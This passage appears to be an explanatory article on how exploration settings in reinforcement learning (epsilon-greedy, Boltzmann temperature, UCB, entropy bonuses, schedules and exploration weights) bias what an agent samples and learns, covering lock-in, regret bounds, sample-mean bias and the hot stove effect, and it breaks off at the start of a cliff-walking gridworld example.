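# How exploration settings bias what a reinforcement-learning agent tries and what it learns

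## How exploration works and how it can bias learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Nobody shows the agent the right answer, and each reward gives it information only about the action it took.

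For that reason, agents have to explore by sometimes trying options that do not currently look best, so they can learn about them. How much they explore, and in which direction, depends on hyperparameters, which are settings people choose before training rather than values the agent learns. People usually choose them to make learning faster or more reliable. But these settings also determine which options the agent gathers evidence about, so they can influence which option it ends up preferring. When that happens, it matters whether the distortion fades with more training, and whether the preferred option is worse than the others or just one of several equally good ones.

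### How an agent values its options

Many agents keep an estimate, written Q(a), for each action a. This is the action value, or Q-value: the total future reward that the agent expects from taking the action. In the simplest setting there is one situation and a handful of options, which researchers call a bandit problem after the slot machine. When the agent takes action a and receives reward r, it updates its estimate:

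Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (r − Q(a))

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the new estimate is 0.55.

Most problems involve sequences of situations, or states, in which an action affects what comes next. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, extends the update to cover them:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and the "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions b available in s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed quantity is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when the outcome is better than the agent had estimated.

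When values are stored in a table, both rules update only the entry for the action just taken, so an untried action keeps its starting estimate, however wrong it is. An agent with a greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. If an untried action starts at 0 but would yield a reward of 10, the agent will never choose that action as long as another has an estimate above 0.

### Rules for exploring

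The most common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, which has one hyperparameter, ε. With probability 1 − ε the agent acts greedily, and with probability ε it picks at random among all k options, so each option has at least an ε/k chance of selection. The random pick doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so a very poor option is as likely to be picked as one that is nearly the best.

Boltzmann exploration grades the options by their estimates:

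P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favor options with higher estimates. If two options have estimates of 1 and 0.5, the agent chooses the first 62% of the time at τ = 1 and over 99% of the time at τ = 0.1. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) points out that this rule ignores how uncertain each estimate is. An average of 0.4 from two tries counts the same as an average of 0.4 from two thousand. The paper proves that any schedule that steadily lowers the temperature either wastes too many tries on bad options or risks committing early to a bad one and never recovering.

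Optimistic initialisation makes an agent explore without randomness. The designer sets every starting estimate to a value Q₀ well above any plausible reward, say 5 where rewards are near 0. Each action the agent tries returns less than its estimate, so the estimate drops and the greedy choice moves to an untried action. Q₀ is the hyperparameter, and the exploration it causes ends once the estimates have come down.

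Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for uncertainty. At step t the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a))

where N(a) counts how often it has tried a, and c sets the size of the bonus. Since ln t keeps growing while N(a) stands still for a neglected option, every option eventually gets another turn.

The entropy bonus works differently, because it enters the objective itself. Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy π spreads its probability: H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when all options are equally likely. Training then maximises

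expected reward + β H(π)

with β as the hyperparameter. An agent that trains on this sum earns credit for staying varied, whether or not the variety teaches it anything.

### Schedules: how much exploration, and when

An exploration schedule is the rule that sets ε over the course of training, and designers often choose one that reduces exploration over time. A constant schedule keeps ε the same. A linear schedule lowers it by the same amount at each step. The simulated firms in *The impact of surplus sharing on the outcomes of specific investments* (2023) follow a linear schedule, starting with entirely random choices and exploring no further once ε reaches 0 at a set time. An exponential (or geometric) schedule repeatedly multiplies ε by a fixed factor. In *Biasing Exploration towards Positive Error for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Parker and Sheppard (2025) start some of their agents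 at ε = 0.9 and multiply ε by 0.99 after each episode (one complete attempt at the task).

Theorists also study power schedules, in which ε = 1/t^p. *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning* (2021) derives a performance bound that converges fastest when p = 1/3, and uses "starvation" to mean that the agent samples the best action too rarely.

Adding up ε over the steps gives the expected number of exploratory picks, which makes schedules easy to compare.

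| Schedule | ε at step t | Picks by step 5,000 | Picks by step 25,000 | Picks if training never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 500 | 2,500 | unlimited |
| Linear | 1 − t/5,000, then 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Exponential | exp(−0.0004 t) | about 2,160 | about 2,500 | about 2,500 |
| Power, p = 1/3 | 1/t^(1/3) | about 440 | about 1,280 | unlimited |
| Power, p = 1 | 1/t | about 9 | about 11 | unlimited |

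Schedules with the same total number of picks can make them at very different times. The constant schedule in the table reaches 2,500 picks only at step 25,000, while the exponential one makes most of its picks in the first 5,000 steps.

Bailey and Guy (2025), in *Optimizing Metachronal Paddling with Reinforcement Learning at Low Reynolds Number*, trained a simulated swimmer with three pairs of paddles under five schedules for ε, with ten runs each. Swimming speed did not improve over the episodes when ε was constant at 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Geometric decay produced faster strokes, and slow decay, which multiplied ε by 0.99 each episode, worked better than multiplying it by 0.75.

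### Exploration weights

So far each exploratory pick under epsilon-greedy has been an even lottery. A designer can load it. An exploration weight w_i is an added hyperparameter that makes option i likelier or less likely to come up when the agent explores:

P(i, given that the agent explores) = w_i / Σ_j w_j

Take 15 options and the exponential schedule ε_t = exp(−0.0004 t). The agent makes about 2,500 exploratory picks in all, or about 167 per option when the weights are equal. Now give one option a weight of 3 and leave the other fourteen at 1. The weights sum to 17, so the favoured option gets 3/17 of the picks, about 441, and each of the others about 147. The favoured option gains a great deal and each of the rest loses only 12%, so someone who checked only whether the other options still received a fair number of tries would see little amiss. (Some of these picks land on the option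 that already looks best, since the lottery includes it.)

Parker and Sheppard published a similar method. Their agent still explores with probability ε, but it chooses each exploratory action with probability proportional to exp(Z/τ), where Z is the latest temporal-difference error for that action. The agent therefore favors actions that did better than estimated when last tried, and τ controls how strongly it favors them.

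Biased exploration can help. In a small maze with a modest reward near the start and a larger one far away, Parker and Sheppard found that their agents scored above 3.8 on average, with the far reward worth 4 and the near one worth 2. Agents that chose exploratory actions with equal probability averaged below zero. Parker and Sheppard also warn that too narrow a bias can lead to a worse policy, and that if exploration declines too quickly, a nearby reward with a large positive error can keep the agent from finding a better distant one. Their method has a safeguard that a fixed weight of 3 lacks, because its weights become more equal as the estimates improve and the errors shrink.

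### The feedback loop

The agent acts on its estimates while it is still forming them. Each choice produces data about one option, which changes that option's estimate, and the estimates then influence the next choice. A skew in the agent's random choices therefore matters more than it would if the agent only collected data for someone else to analyse later.

The agent corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. It keeps choosing an option it overrates, so the rewards bring the estimate down, but it avoids an option it underrates and gathers little data that could correct the estimate. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, trace a systematic, unintended preference for low-risk options to this mechanism. An option with variable rewards sometimes has a bad run, after which an epsilon-greedy agent samples it less and keeps a pessimistic estimate.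 An option that always gives the same reward has no bad runs, so the agent comes to behave as if it disliked risk.

An exploration weight can start the loop in favour of a chosen option. Suppose that all 15 options pay exactly 1, that every estimate starts at 0, and that α = 0.1. Nearly all of the first 100 steps are exploratory, and during them the option with weight 3 gets about 17 tries and each of the others about 6. The favoured option's estimate rises to 0.83, while the others reach about 0.47. The greedy choice then goes to the favoured option even though all the options pay the same, so that option gets still more data.

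The starting values matter as much as the weight, because the same weight can push early behaviour in opposite directions depending on where the estimates start. If every estimate starts at 2 instead, the estimate for the most-tried option falls furthest, to about 1.17 compared with 1.53 for the others, so a greedy agent chooses one of the others.

### What exploration settings can change

The weight first affects how often the agent samples an option. Exploration settings can also change how accurately it values an option and, in some cases, what it is in effect trying to maximise.

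Accuracy can suffer without any visible loss of performance. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, ran Q-learning 100 times at each of several values of ε on a grid with obstacles, and checked the learned values against the exact ones. With ε at 0, 0.25 or 0.5, no run got the value of every position right. At 0.75, 76% of runs did, and at 0.9 and 1 all of them did. Yet the low settings were quicker to find the correct value of the starting position, which is all that an agent needs if it only ever sets out from there. (Even ε = 0 worked for that purpose, because each step had a cost and so untried moves looked cheaper than tried ones, much as under optimistic initialisation.)

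Such gaps show up when circumstances change. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner and then tested them from another. Both epsilon-greedy and UCB agents soon mastered the training route. The UCB agents also reliably took the best path from the new corner, while the epsilon-greedy agents did worse and varied widely from run to run. The two methods would have looked equal if compared only on the training task.

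Exploration can also change what the agent maximises, and better estimates do not undo this. The change can happen through on-policy learning, in which the agent learns the value of its actual behaviour, including exploratory actions. An entropy bonus changes the objective explicitly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a paper on training language models from human feedback, derives the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. Under this policy, the probability of each response y is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which is the Boltzmann formula with true rewards in place of estimates.

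Suppose one answer is worth 1, ten others are worth 0.9 each, and β = 0.1. The best possible policy under the combined objective gives the best answer about 21% of the probability and splits the other 79% among the ten inferior ones, because spreading probability over many near-equal answers increases entropy. Lowering β to 0.01 gives the best answer more than 99.9%. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) finds the same kind of harm in complex control problems, where the entropy term can lead the agent to settle on policies that earn less reward than others available.

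### Passing and lasting bias

A bias is passing if it disappears with enough further training, and lasting otherwise. Which kind it is depends at least as much on the schedule as on the weight.

In the earlier example, with 15 options and estimates starting at 0, the favoured option's estimate soon reaches 1. If one of the options with weight 1 instead gives a reward of 1.05, its estimate takes 29 tries to rise above 1. Under the schedule exp(−0.0004 t), it gets those tries by about step 550 and the agent switches to it, so the bias passes. If exploration decays ten times faster, as exp(−0.004 t), the agent makes only about 250 exploratory picks in total. The better option gets about 15 of them, its estimate stalls near 0.83, and in a typical run the agent stays with the favoured option for good. With equal weights, most runs would still settle on an inferior option because there is so little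 exploration, but chance would decide which one.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give conditions under which such errors eventually disappear. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state that it keeps visiting, and its policy must become greedy in the limit. They call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. If the values are stored in a table and the step sizes shrink suitably, the estimates then converge to the true optimal values, whatever the positive exploration weight. Setting ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts visits to the state and c lies between 0 and 1, meets the conditions. Exponential decay does not, because it produces only a finite number of exploratory picks. The guarantee applies only in the limit, and a real run may include very little exploration,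 as in the 1/t row of the table, which has about 11 exploratory picks in 25,000 steps.

An agent whose value estimates converge to the true values can still favour one of several equally good options. Haupt and Narayanan proved this for an epsilon-greedy agent choosing between a certain payoff and a symmetric gamble with the same average. If ε falls to zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring, the probability that it chooses the certain payoff approaches 1. This preference is lasting but doesn't reduce average reward. When they simulated a gamble that was slightly better on average (anything from −1 to 1.2, against a certain 0), the agent still favoured the certain payoff for a long time, which reduced its average reward until the bias faded.

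In practice, people judge this from finite runs. Bailey and Guy trained a two-paddle version of their swimmer 100 times at each of three training lengths. Short training produced either of two strokes, depending on chance. The longest training produced the faster stroke every time, as one would expect if the effect were temporary. But agreement between runs does not prove that the agent has found the best option. When Bailey and Guy lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.98, every run of the longest training produced the worse stroke.

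## Choosing between two options: how early bad luck becomes permanent

The simplest problem in which exploration can go badly wrong has two options. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is higher by Δ, called the gap. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this pair to show how a Boltzmann agent can settle permanently on the worse option. One unlucky result from the better option near the start is enough, if the agent is already too close to greedy to try that option again.

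### Two ways to get the temperature wrong

In slot-machine language, each option is an arm and each choice is a pull. Researchers score an agent by its regret, which is the reward it loses, on average, by not pulling the best arm every time. With two arms, regret after T steps is simply

R_T = Δ × (expected number of pulls of the worse arm)

An agent that keeps pulling the worse arm at a steady rate has linear regret, so doubling the length of the run doubles the regret. A good agent's regret over T pulls grows only like log T (all logarithms here are natural). Lai and Robbins proved that regret cannot grow more slowly than this for an agent that must perform well on more than one problem.

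The Boltzmann agent here estimates each arm's value by its average reward so far. It pulls arm a with probability proportional to exp(η_t × average reward of a), where η_t = 1/τ is the inverse temperature, and becomes greedier as η_t rises. The schedule for η_t is its only exploration setting.

Suppose first that the agent already knows both averages exactly. It still pulls the worse arm with probability 1/(1 + exp(η_t Δ)), because Boltzmann choice is always random. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that regret grows faster than log T/Δ unless η_t grows at least as fast as log(tΔ²)/Δ. For a gap of 0.1, the inverse temperature η_t must be roughly 10 log t in the long run to avoid this. An agent that uses 4 log t instead still pulls the worse arm 2.5% of the time at step 10,000, and by then it has pulled that arm about 390 times without learning anything.

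Cooling faster avoids this waste but brings a worse problem. By their Theorem 1, regret on this pair of arms is linear if η_t is above 2 log t from the first step. (The proof covers schedules of at least c log t, for any c greater than 2.) When the gap is below 1/2, log t/Δ is larger than 2 log t, so a schedule that cools fast enough to stop wasting pulls also cools fast enough to risk getting stuck. With a gap of 0.1, the schedule 4 log t both wastes pulls and risks getting stuck.

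### One bad pull

The second fault is easiest to see in numbers. Take Δ = 0.1 and η_t = 4 log t. Suppose the agent already knows that the certain arm pays 1/2, and spends step 1 on the better arm. With probability 0.4 that pull pays 0. The agent's estimates are now 0 for the better arm and 1/2 for the worse one, so at step t it goes back to the better arm with probability

1/(1 + exp(4 log t × 1/2)) = 1/(1 + t²)

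That is 20% at step 2, 10% at step 3 and about 1% at step 10. The chance that the agent never goes back is the product of its chances of staying away at every step from t = 2 onwards:

∏ t²/(1 + t²) = 2π/sinh(π) ≈ 0.54

Multiplying by the 0.4 chance of the bad first pull gives about a 22% chance that the agent pulls the better arm once and never again. This is lock-in, where the agent no longer tries an option often enough to correct a wrong estimate of it.

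More training does not correct the agent's bias toward the worse option. An agent that has avoided the better option until step 10 has a 91% chance of avoiding it permanently, and by step 100 the chance is 99%.

The 22% leaves out agents that return to the better arm, receive another 0 (again with probability 0.4) and so still have an average of 0 for it. Counting every run in which the better arm never gives a reward raises the share to about 28%. Under this schedule, an agent whose average for the better arm has fallen to 0.4 will keep returning to it and eventually correct the error. The error can become permanent once the average falls below 1/4, because the chances of returning then shrink so fast that their sum is finite.

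A locked-in agent loses 0.1 per step, or 1,000 over 10,000 steps. Since 28% of runs lock in, the average loss across all runs is about 280, compared with about 39 from the needless pulls described above. The 280 average doesn't show how uneven the losses are, since most runs lose little and the rest lose nearly the maximum possible.

How often lock-in happens depends on the speed of cooling. The table uses the same two arms, with a gap of 0.1.

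| Inverse temperature | Chance of going back at step t, after a 0 | Chance of never going back, after a 0 | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 log t | 1/(1 + t) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 log t | 1/(1 + t²) | 54% | 22% |
| 6 log t | 1/(1 + t³) | 82% | 33% |
| 8 log t | 1/(1 + t⁴) | 92% | 37% |
| Greedy from step 2 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

The row for 2 log t is the boundary case. The terms 1/(1 + t) add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to go back eventually, and the chance that it has not gone back after T steps is 2/(T + 1).

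The general proof follows the same steps. With probability at least (1/2 − Δ)^t₀, the better arm gives no reward during the first t₀ steps. After that, the chance of returning to the better arm at step t is at most t^(−c/2). When c is above 2, these chances have a finite sum, so for a large enough t₀ the sum over the remaining steps is below 1/2. The agent therefore has a fixed positive probability of staying with the worse arm forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

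A designer can shift these odds with an exploration weight, for example by multiplying one arm's term in the Boltzmann formula by 3. Putting this weight on the worse arm raises the share of runs that never go back from 22% to about 32%, while putting it on the better arm lowers the share to about 8%. The weight matters only while t² is still small, but those first few steps decide the outcome.

### More first samples do not remove the problem

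An agent that samples each arm several times before judging it is less likely to see only zeros from the better one. With ten samples of each arm, the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000.

The all-zeros calculation understates the risk, because the better arm doesn't need to fail every time. It only needs to fall behind and stay there. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, model a line of customers who each read all the earlier reviews and then choose one of two products. If every customer picks the product with the better average, the line behaves like a greedy agent. Banihashem and colleagues find that the chance of nearly all customers ending up with the worse product scales with the gap between the two, essentially without the exponential decline in the number of initial samples that the all-zeros calculation suggests. They describe this as the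 first general result on the failure of greedy choice in bandits.

Their model also covers customers who are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic about products with few reviews. Any fixed amount of optimism still leaves a fixed chance of failure, although that chance can shrink exponentially as optimism grows. Pessimism gives no protection. But a small fraction of strongly optimistic customers protects everyone else, because their reviews make the available information more accurate.

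A greedy agent can get stuck even when a reward from one arm carries information about the others, which might let it correct its estimate of an arm without pulling it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that in some of these problems the agent has a constant probability of becoming permanently stuck on a "decoy" arm.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to delay the cooling. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' Theorem 2, the agent holds the inverse temperature at 1 for the first

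16 e K log T / Δ²

steps, where K is the number of arms, and then jumps to log(tΔ²)/Δ. During the flat phase it pulls the arms almost evenly, so by the end it has good estimates of both. Regret then stays of order K log T/Δ².

But the designer must know the gap and the length of the run in advance. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, the flat phase takes about 120,000 steps and adds about 5,700 to regret, far less than the lock-in loss, which averages about 28,000 over all runs. With only 10,000 steps, the formula gives a flat phase of about 80,000 steps, eight times the length of the run. A shorter phase would probably be enough, since constants in such proofs tend to be larger than necessary, but how much shorter depends on the gap, which the agent is still trying to learn.

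Another option is to set a minimum probability of choosing each arm. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proposed a Boltzmann schedule that meets their GLIE conditions by keeping this probability at 1/t or more. This prevents permanent lock-in, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct problems in which the schedule's regret is nearly linear.

Their own preferred remedy changes what the temperature responds to. Boltzmann choice has an equivalent form: add a random number from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each arm's score η_t × average, and pull the arm with the highest total. In that form, the rule's disregard for uncertainty shows up as noise of the same size for every arm. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration scales the noise by the sample count instead. The agent pulls the arm with the highest value of

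average of a + (C/√N(a)) × Z(a)

where N(a) counts the pulls of arm a, Z(a) is the Gumbel noise and C is a constant that should match the spread of the rewards.

In the worked example, C = 1/2 suits rewards between 0 and 1. The better arm has one pull and an average of 0, so its noise stays large until the agent pulls it again. Until then, the chance of pulling it is roughly 30% at every step, whereas under the 4 log t schedule it falls to 1% by step 10. The designer doesn't need to know the gap or the length of the run, but the regret bound grows like log² T/Δ, somewhat faster than UCB's log T/Δ. The designer must also still choose C. If C is too small, the guarantee still holds, but the regret bound grows exponentially with the true spread of the rewards.

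Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, keep the ordinary Boltzmann rule but interrupt it with forced pulls of every arm. In round i, the agent first pulls each arm about c·i^α times, whatever its estimates, and then follows the Boltzmann rule for K × 2^i steps, where K is the number of arms. The number of forced pulls grows slowly while the Boltzmann phases double in length, so forced pulls soon make up a tiny share of the run. With two arms and c = α = 1, ten rounds contain 110 forced pulls and 4,092 Boltzmann steps. Half the forced pulls go to the worse arm, which reduces expected reward by 5.5 in total if the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1.

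The resulting regret is of order K log^(1+α) T, and the designer can make α as small as desired. But the bound also contains a constant that does not depend on T. For a gap of 0.1 and c = α = 1, this constant exceeds 10^1,300, so the bound does not usefully limit regret in a run of any practical length. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Gupta and colleagues used their algorithm to speed up the training of image and letter classifiers, and found that very small amounts of forced exploration worked well.

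Some agents avoid permanent lock-in without any added mechanism. A policy-gradient agent stores a preference score for each arm rather than an estimate of its value, and it adjusts all the scores after every reward. The adjustment to the score of an arm it did not pull is proportional to that arm's current probability, so the probability falls more slowly as it gets smaller. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that no arm's probability can shrink faster than about 1/t. This is the boundary case in the table above, where the agent pulls every arm infinitely often and ends up on the best one.

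Eventual success can still take a very long time. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the regret of the same kind of agent, but only for learning rates that are small relative to the gap Δ and smaller still for longer runs. For two arms, the learning rate can be at most of order Δ/log n, where n is the number of steps. To set it, the designer needs to know the gap and the length of the run, the same two quantities that the flat phase required.

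### The same trade-off in longer tasks

A similar tension appears when actions lead to new situations. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, study Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration and an inverse temperature of b log n. Part of their bound on regret after N steps grows like

N^(1 − b × gap/2)

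where the gap is now the smallest difference in value between a best action and an inferior one in any state. A large b would make this term small, but b has to stay small for the agent to keep exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the conditions of the theorem limit b to 0.0125. With a gap of 0.1 the exponent is then 0.9994, which is linear for all practical purposes.

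Mixing in uniformly random actions with a slowly falling probability, as in epsilon-greedy exploration, improves the bound to nearly N^(9/10) and removes its dependence on the gap. These bounds are upper limits on regret, so the plain Boltzmann agent may do better than its bound. Still, they suggest that sometimes choosing uniformly among all actions offers a protection that a value-based rule lacks.

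### When lock-in does little harm

All of this assumes that the agent has few options and abandons one that is noticeably better than the one it keeps. Getting stuck matters much less when there are many options and some are nearly as good as the best.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, test a Boltzmann agent with rising inverse temperature on arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1. Each arm's chance of giving a 1 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 20 arms and 50,000 steps, committing early leads to much higher regret. A greedy agent that pulls each arm once and then follows the averages has a mean regret of 1,056, and the Boltzmann agent has 604. Thompson sampling, which tracks how uncertain each estimate is, has 102. With 100 arms, the greedy and Boltzmann agents do about as well as Thompson sampling. In shorter runs of 5,000 steps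 with 400 arms, the Boltzmann agent does slightly better than Thompson sampling, with a regret of 398 against 444.

The agents have not become better at finding the single best arm. There are simply so many good arms that when an agent abandons one after bad luck, it usually lands on another that pays almost as much. Overman and Bayati prove that regret in this setting is at most of order m + T/m, up to logarithmic factors. They also confirm that the protection depends on having many good arms. When they made such arms rarer, the greedy agent's regret grew about ninefold with 50 arms but only 2.3-fold with 400. (They offer the result as an analogy for language-model training, where a model may have many correct answers to choose from.)

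One of their variants multiplies each arm's Boltzmann term by a factor that reflects a prior guess about how good the arm is, which is similar to an exploration weight. With noisy guesses, 20 arms and 50,000 steps, the weighted agent had a mean regret of 1,448, compared with 721 for the unweighted agent. The weighted agent kept returning to arms that the guesses overrated.

Starting values can cause lock-in or prevent it. Overman and Bayati also tried agents that begin with a prior estimate for every arm instead of pulling each one once. If the estimates all start at 1/2, the estimate for the first arm to pay out rises to 2/3, above every untried arm, and a greedy agent then repeats that arm for a long time whether or not it is good. If the estimates start at 0.9 and carry the weight of one observation, a single failure drops an arm's estimate to 0.45 and the agent moves on to an untried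 arm. This second approach, called optimistic initialisation, kept some agents cycling through bad arms in the longer runs, and it clearly beat the simpler methods only when there were 2,000 arms.

### Why a neglected option looks worse than it is

Lock-in biases the agent's estimates as well as its choices. In the two-arm example, the better arm pays 0.6 on average. The agent's estimate of it stays at 0 forever in about 28% of runs and approaches 0.6 in nearly all the others. Someone who averaged the final estimates over many runs would get roughly 0.43 and might conclude that this arm is worse than the one that always pays 1/2.

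Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this kind of underestimate is very general. The expected average of every option is at or below its true mean whenever two conditions hold. First, a higher average for an option never makes the agent less likely to choose it, other things being equal. Second, if the agent does not choose an option, that option's past results do not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and UCB-type rules all meet these conditions. Under them, an option's expected average is strictly below its true mean if the number of times the agent tries the option depends on that option's results.

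Their smallest example takes three draws. A greedy agent tosses each of two coins once, and then tosses whichever did better a second time. If there is a tie, it tosses coin 1. Suppose both coins are fair, with heads worth 1 and tails worth 0. The four possible openings are equally likely:

| First toss of coin 1 | First toss of coin 2 | Third toss goes to | Expected final average, coin 1 | Expected final average, coin 2 |
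|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | coin 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | coin 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | coin 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | coin 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| | | Mean of the four | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both coins have a true mean of 0.5, but the expected average of each is 0.4375 because the extra toss corrects good luck more often than bad luck. If coin 1's first toss is good, it always gets another, which lowers its average from 1 to an expected 0.75. If its first toss is bad, it gets another only half the time, and otherwise its average stays at 0.

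Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for this bias. The bias in an option's average equals the negative of the covariance between that average and the number of times the agent tried the option, divided by the expected number of tries. Coin 1 has an expected 1.75 tosses and a covariance of about 0.109, which gives a bias of −0.0625, as in the table. If the number of tries doesn't depend on the results, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

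They also warn that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper can mislead. The negative bias holds when the analyst chooses both the option and the stopping time in advance. Stopping an experiment when the results look good pushes the average up instead. If someone tosses a fair coin until the first head, the expected share of heads is 0.69. Picking the option that looks best also pushes the average up. In the three-draw example, the coin with the higher final average has an expected average of 0.6875, although the expected average for each coin separately is 0.4375. After training, an agent's learned values may therefore be too high for its favourite option and too low for those it rejected, and measuring the real difference would require fresh samples.

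An agent can correct an underestimate only if it keeps sampling the option. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of 500 steps with three options whose true means were 2, 1.5 and 1. Under a UCB-type rule, the bias in the best option's sample average soon approached zero. Under the greedy rule, it levelled off below zero because in some runs the agent abandoned the best option after a poor start and never collected the data needed to correct the estimate. The other two options could stay underestimated for a long time under either rule, though the error was smaller under the UCB-type rule.

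### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation researchers had described the same asymmetry years earlier. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, a name that recalls Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They show that repeating what has worked biases people and firms against new options and also against risky ones, much as Haupt and Narayanan found for epsilon-greedy agents. A person who learns this way can look risk-averse or resistant to change without actually disliking risk or change.

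Their remedies resemble raising the temperature. The bias shrinks when the learner adapts more slowly or less precisely, or recalls past results less reliably, because each of these reduces the influence of early outcomes. They also share a drawback with a higher temperature, since the learner persists for longer with options that really are poor.

In the original theory, a bad experience could lead the learner to avoid an option altogether. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that sampling the option less is enough to produce the bias. An epsilon-greedy agent with a constant ε can therefore still develop it, even though the agent never stops trying any option completely. In the main example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive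 or one more if not. The expected average of all the samples is then −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

The bias arises because the learner samples more after a good start than after a bad one. If its first two samples average +1, ten more samples dilute them and its final estimate is 1/6 on average, whereas after a first two that average −1, it takes only one more sample and ends at −2/3 on average. Lucky and unlucky starts of the same size are equally common, but the unlucky ones shift the final estimate more. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, and it changes sign if the learner samples more after a bad start than after a good one.

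Denrell proves a matching result for learners who give more weight to recent payoffs and whose update has the same form as the rule with step size α in the previous section. Even ideal Bayesian learners, who take full account of how few samples they have, are partly affected. Their beliefs are right on average across all learners, but when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, most learners end up with beliefs below that average and a minority with beliefs well above it.

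The result holds mathematically for any learner that samples in this way, but it is less clear how far real people do. Denrell says there is good experimental support for the effect in individuals, and the review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) covers studies that use it to explain risk aversion and mistrust of others. Mistrust fits the theory well because someone who wrongly distrusts a stranger seldom discovers the mistake.

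Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, ran two experiments with restless bandits, whose payoffs change over time according to a hidden random process. The typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, which contradicts the hot stove prediction. Participants were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss. But even after a loss, they were more likely to choose the risky option again than to switch to it after a safe choice. Because of this inertia, they gave the risky option more chances than a learner in Denrell and March's theory would have. Biele and colleagues could account for this behaviour with a model in which people rely on small samples of past experiences that match the current state, instead of a running average of everything they have seen.

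Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, also note that the basic effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, but they did find a related one. In their experiment, 101 people played beekeepers who decided, hive by hive, whether to collect honey. Friendly bees earned them 2 cents and dangerous bees cost them 10. A hive was dangerous only if its bees had a particular combination of two features. Some participants found out which kind of bees a hive held only if they tried to collect its honey, while others found out either way.

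In a later test without feedback, the participants who had learned only from the hives they tried chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the others. Many in the first group seemed to have taken one of the two features as the warning sign, so they avoided a whole group of harmless hives. They were trapped by generalising too broadly and then not checking. Luck in the payoffs played no part, because each kind of bee always gave the same result.

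Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a learning model, which let them separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of its pattern. The model developed a lasting bias against some of the good hives when it received feedback only on the hives it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives.

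## A route beside a cliff: when the exploration rate changes the best policy

The agents in the previous section locked in to a worse option because they had too little data about the better one. Exploration can also change what an agent prefers when data is plentiful. The standard example is a small grid beside a cliff, which Sutton and Barto (2018) use in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* to compare two learning rules.

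An online tutorial, *Temporal Difference Learning*, describes the grid as four rows of twelve cells, with the start in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the bottom-right corner and the cliff in the ten cells between them. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each move gives a reward of −1. A step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest route, up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, takes 13 moves. A route one row higher takes 15.

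### Two update rules

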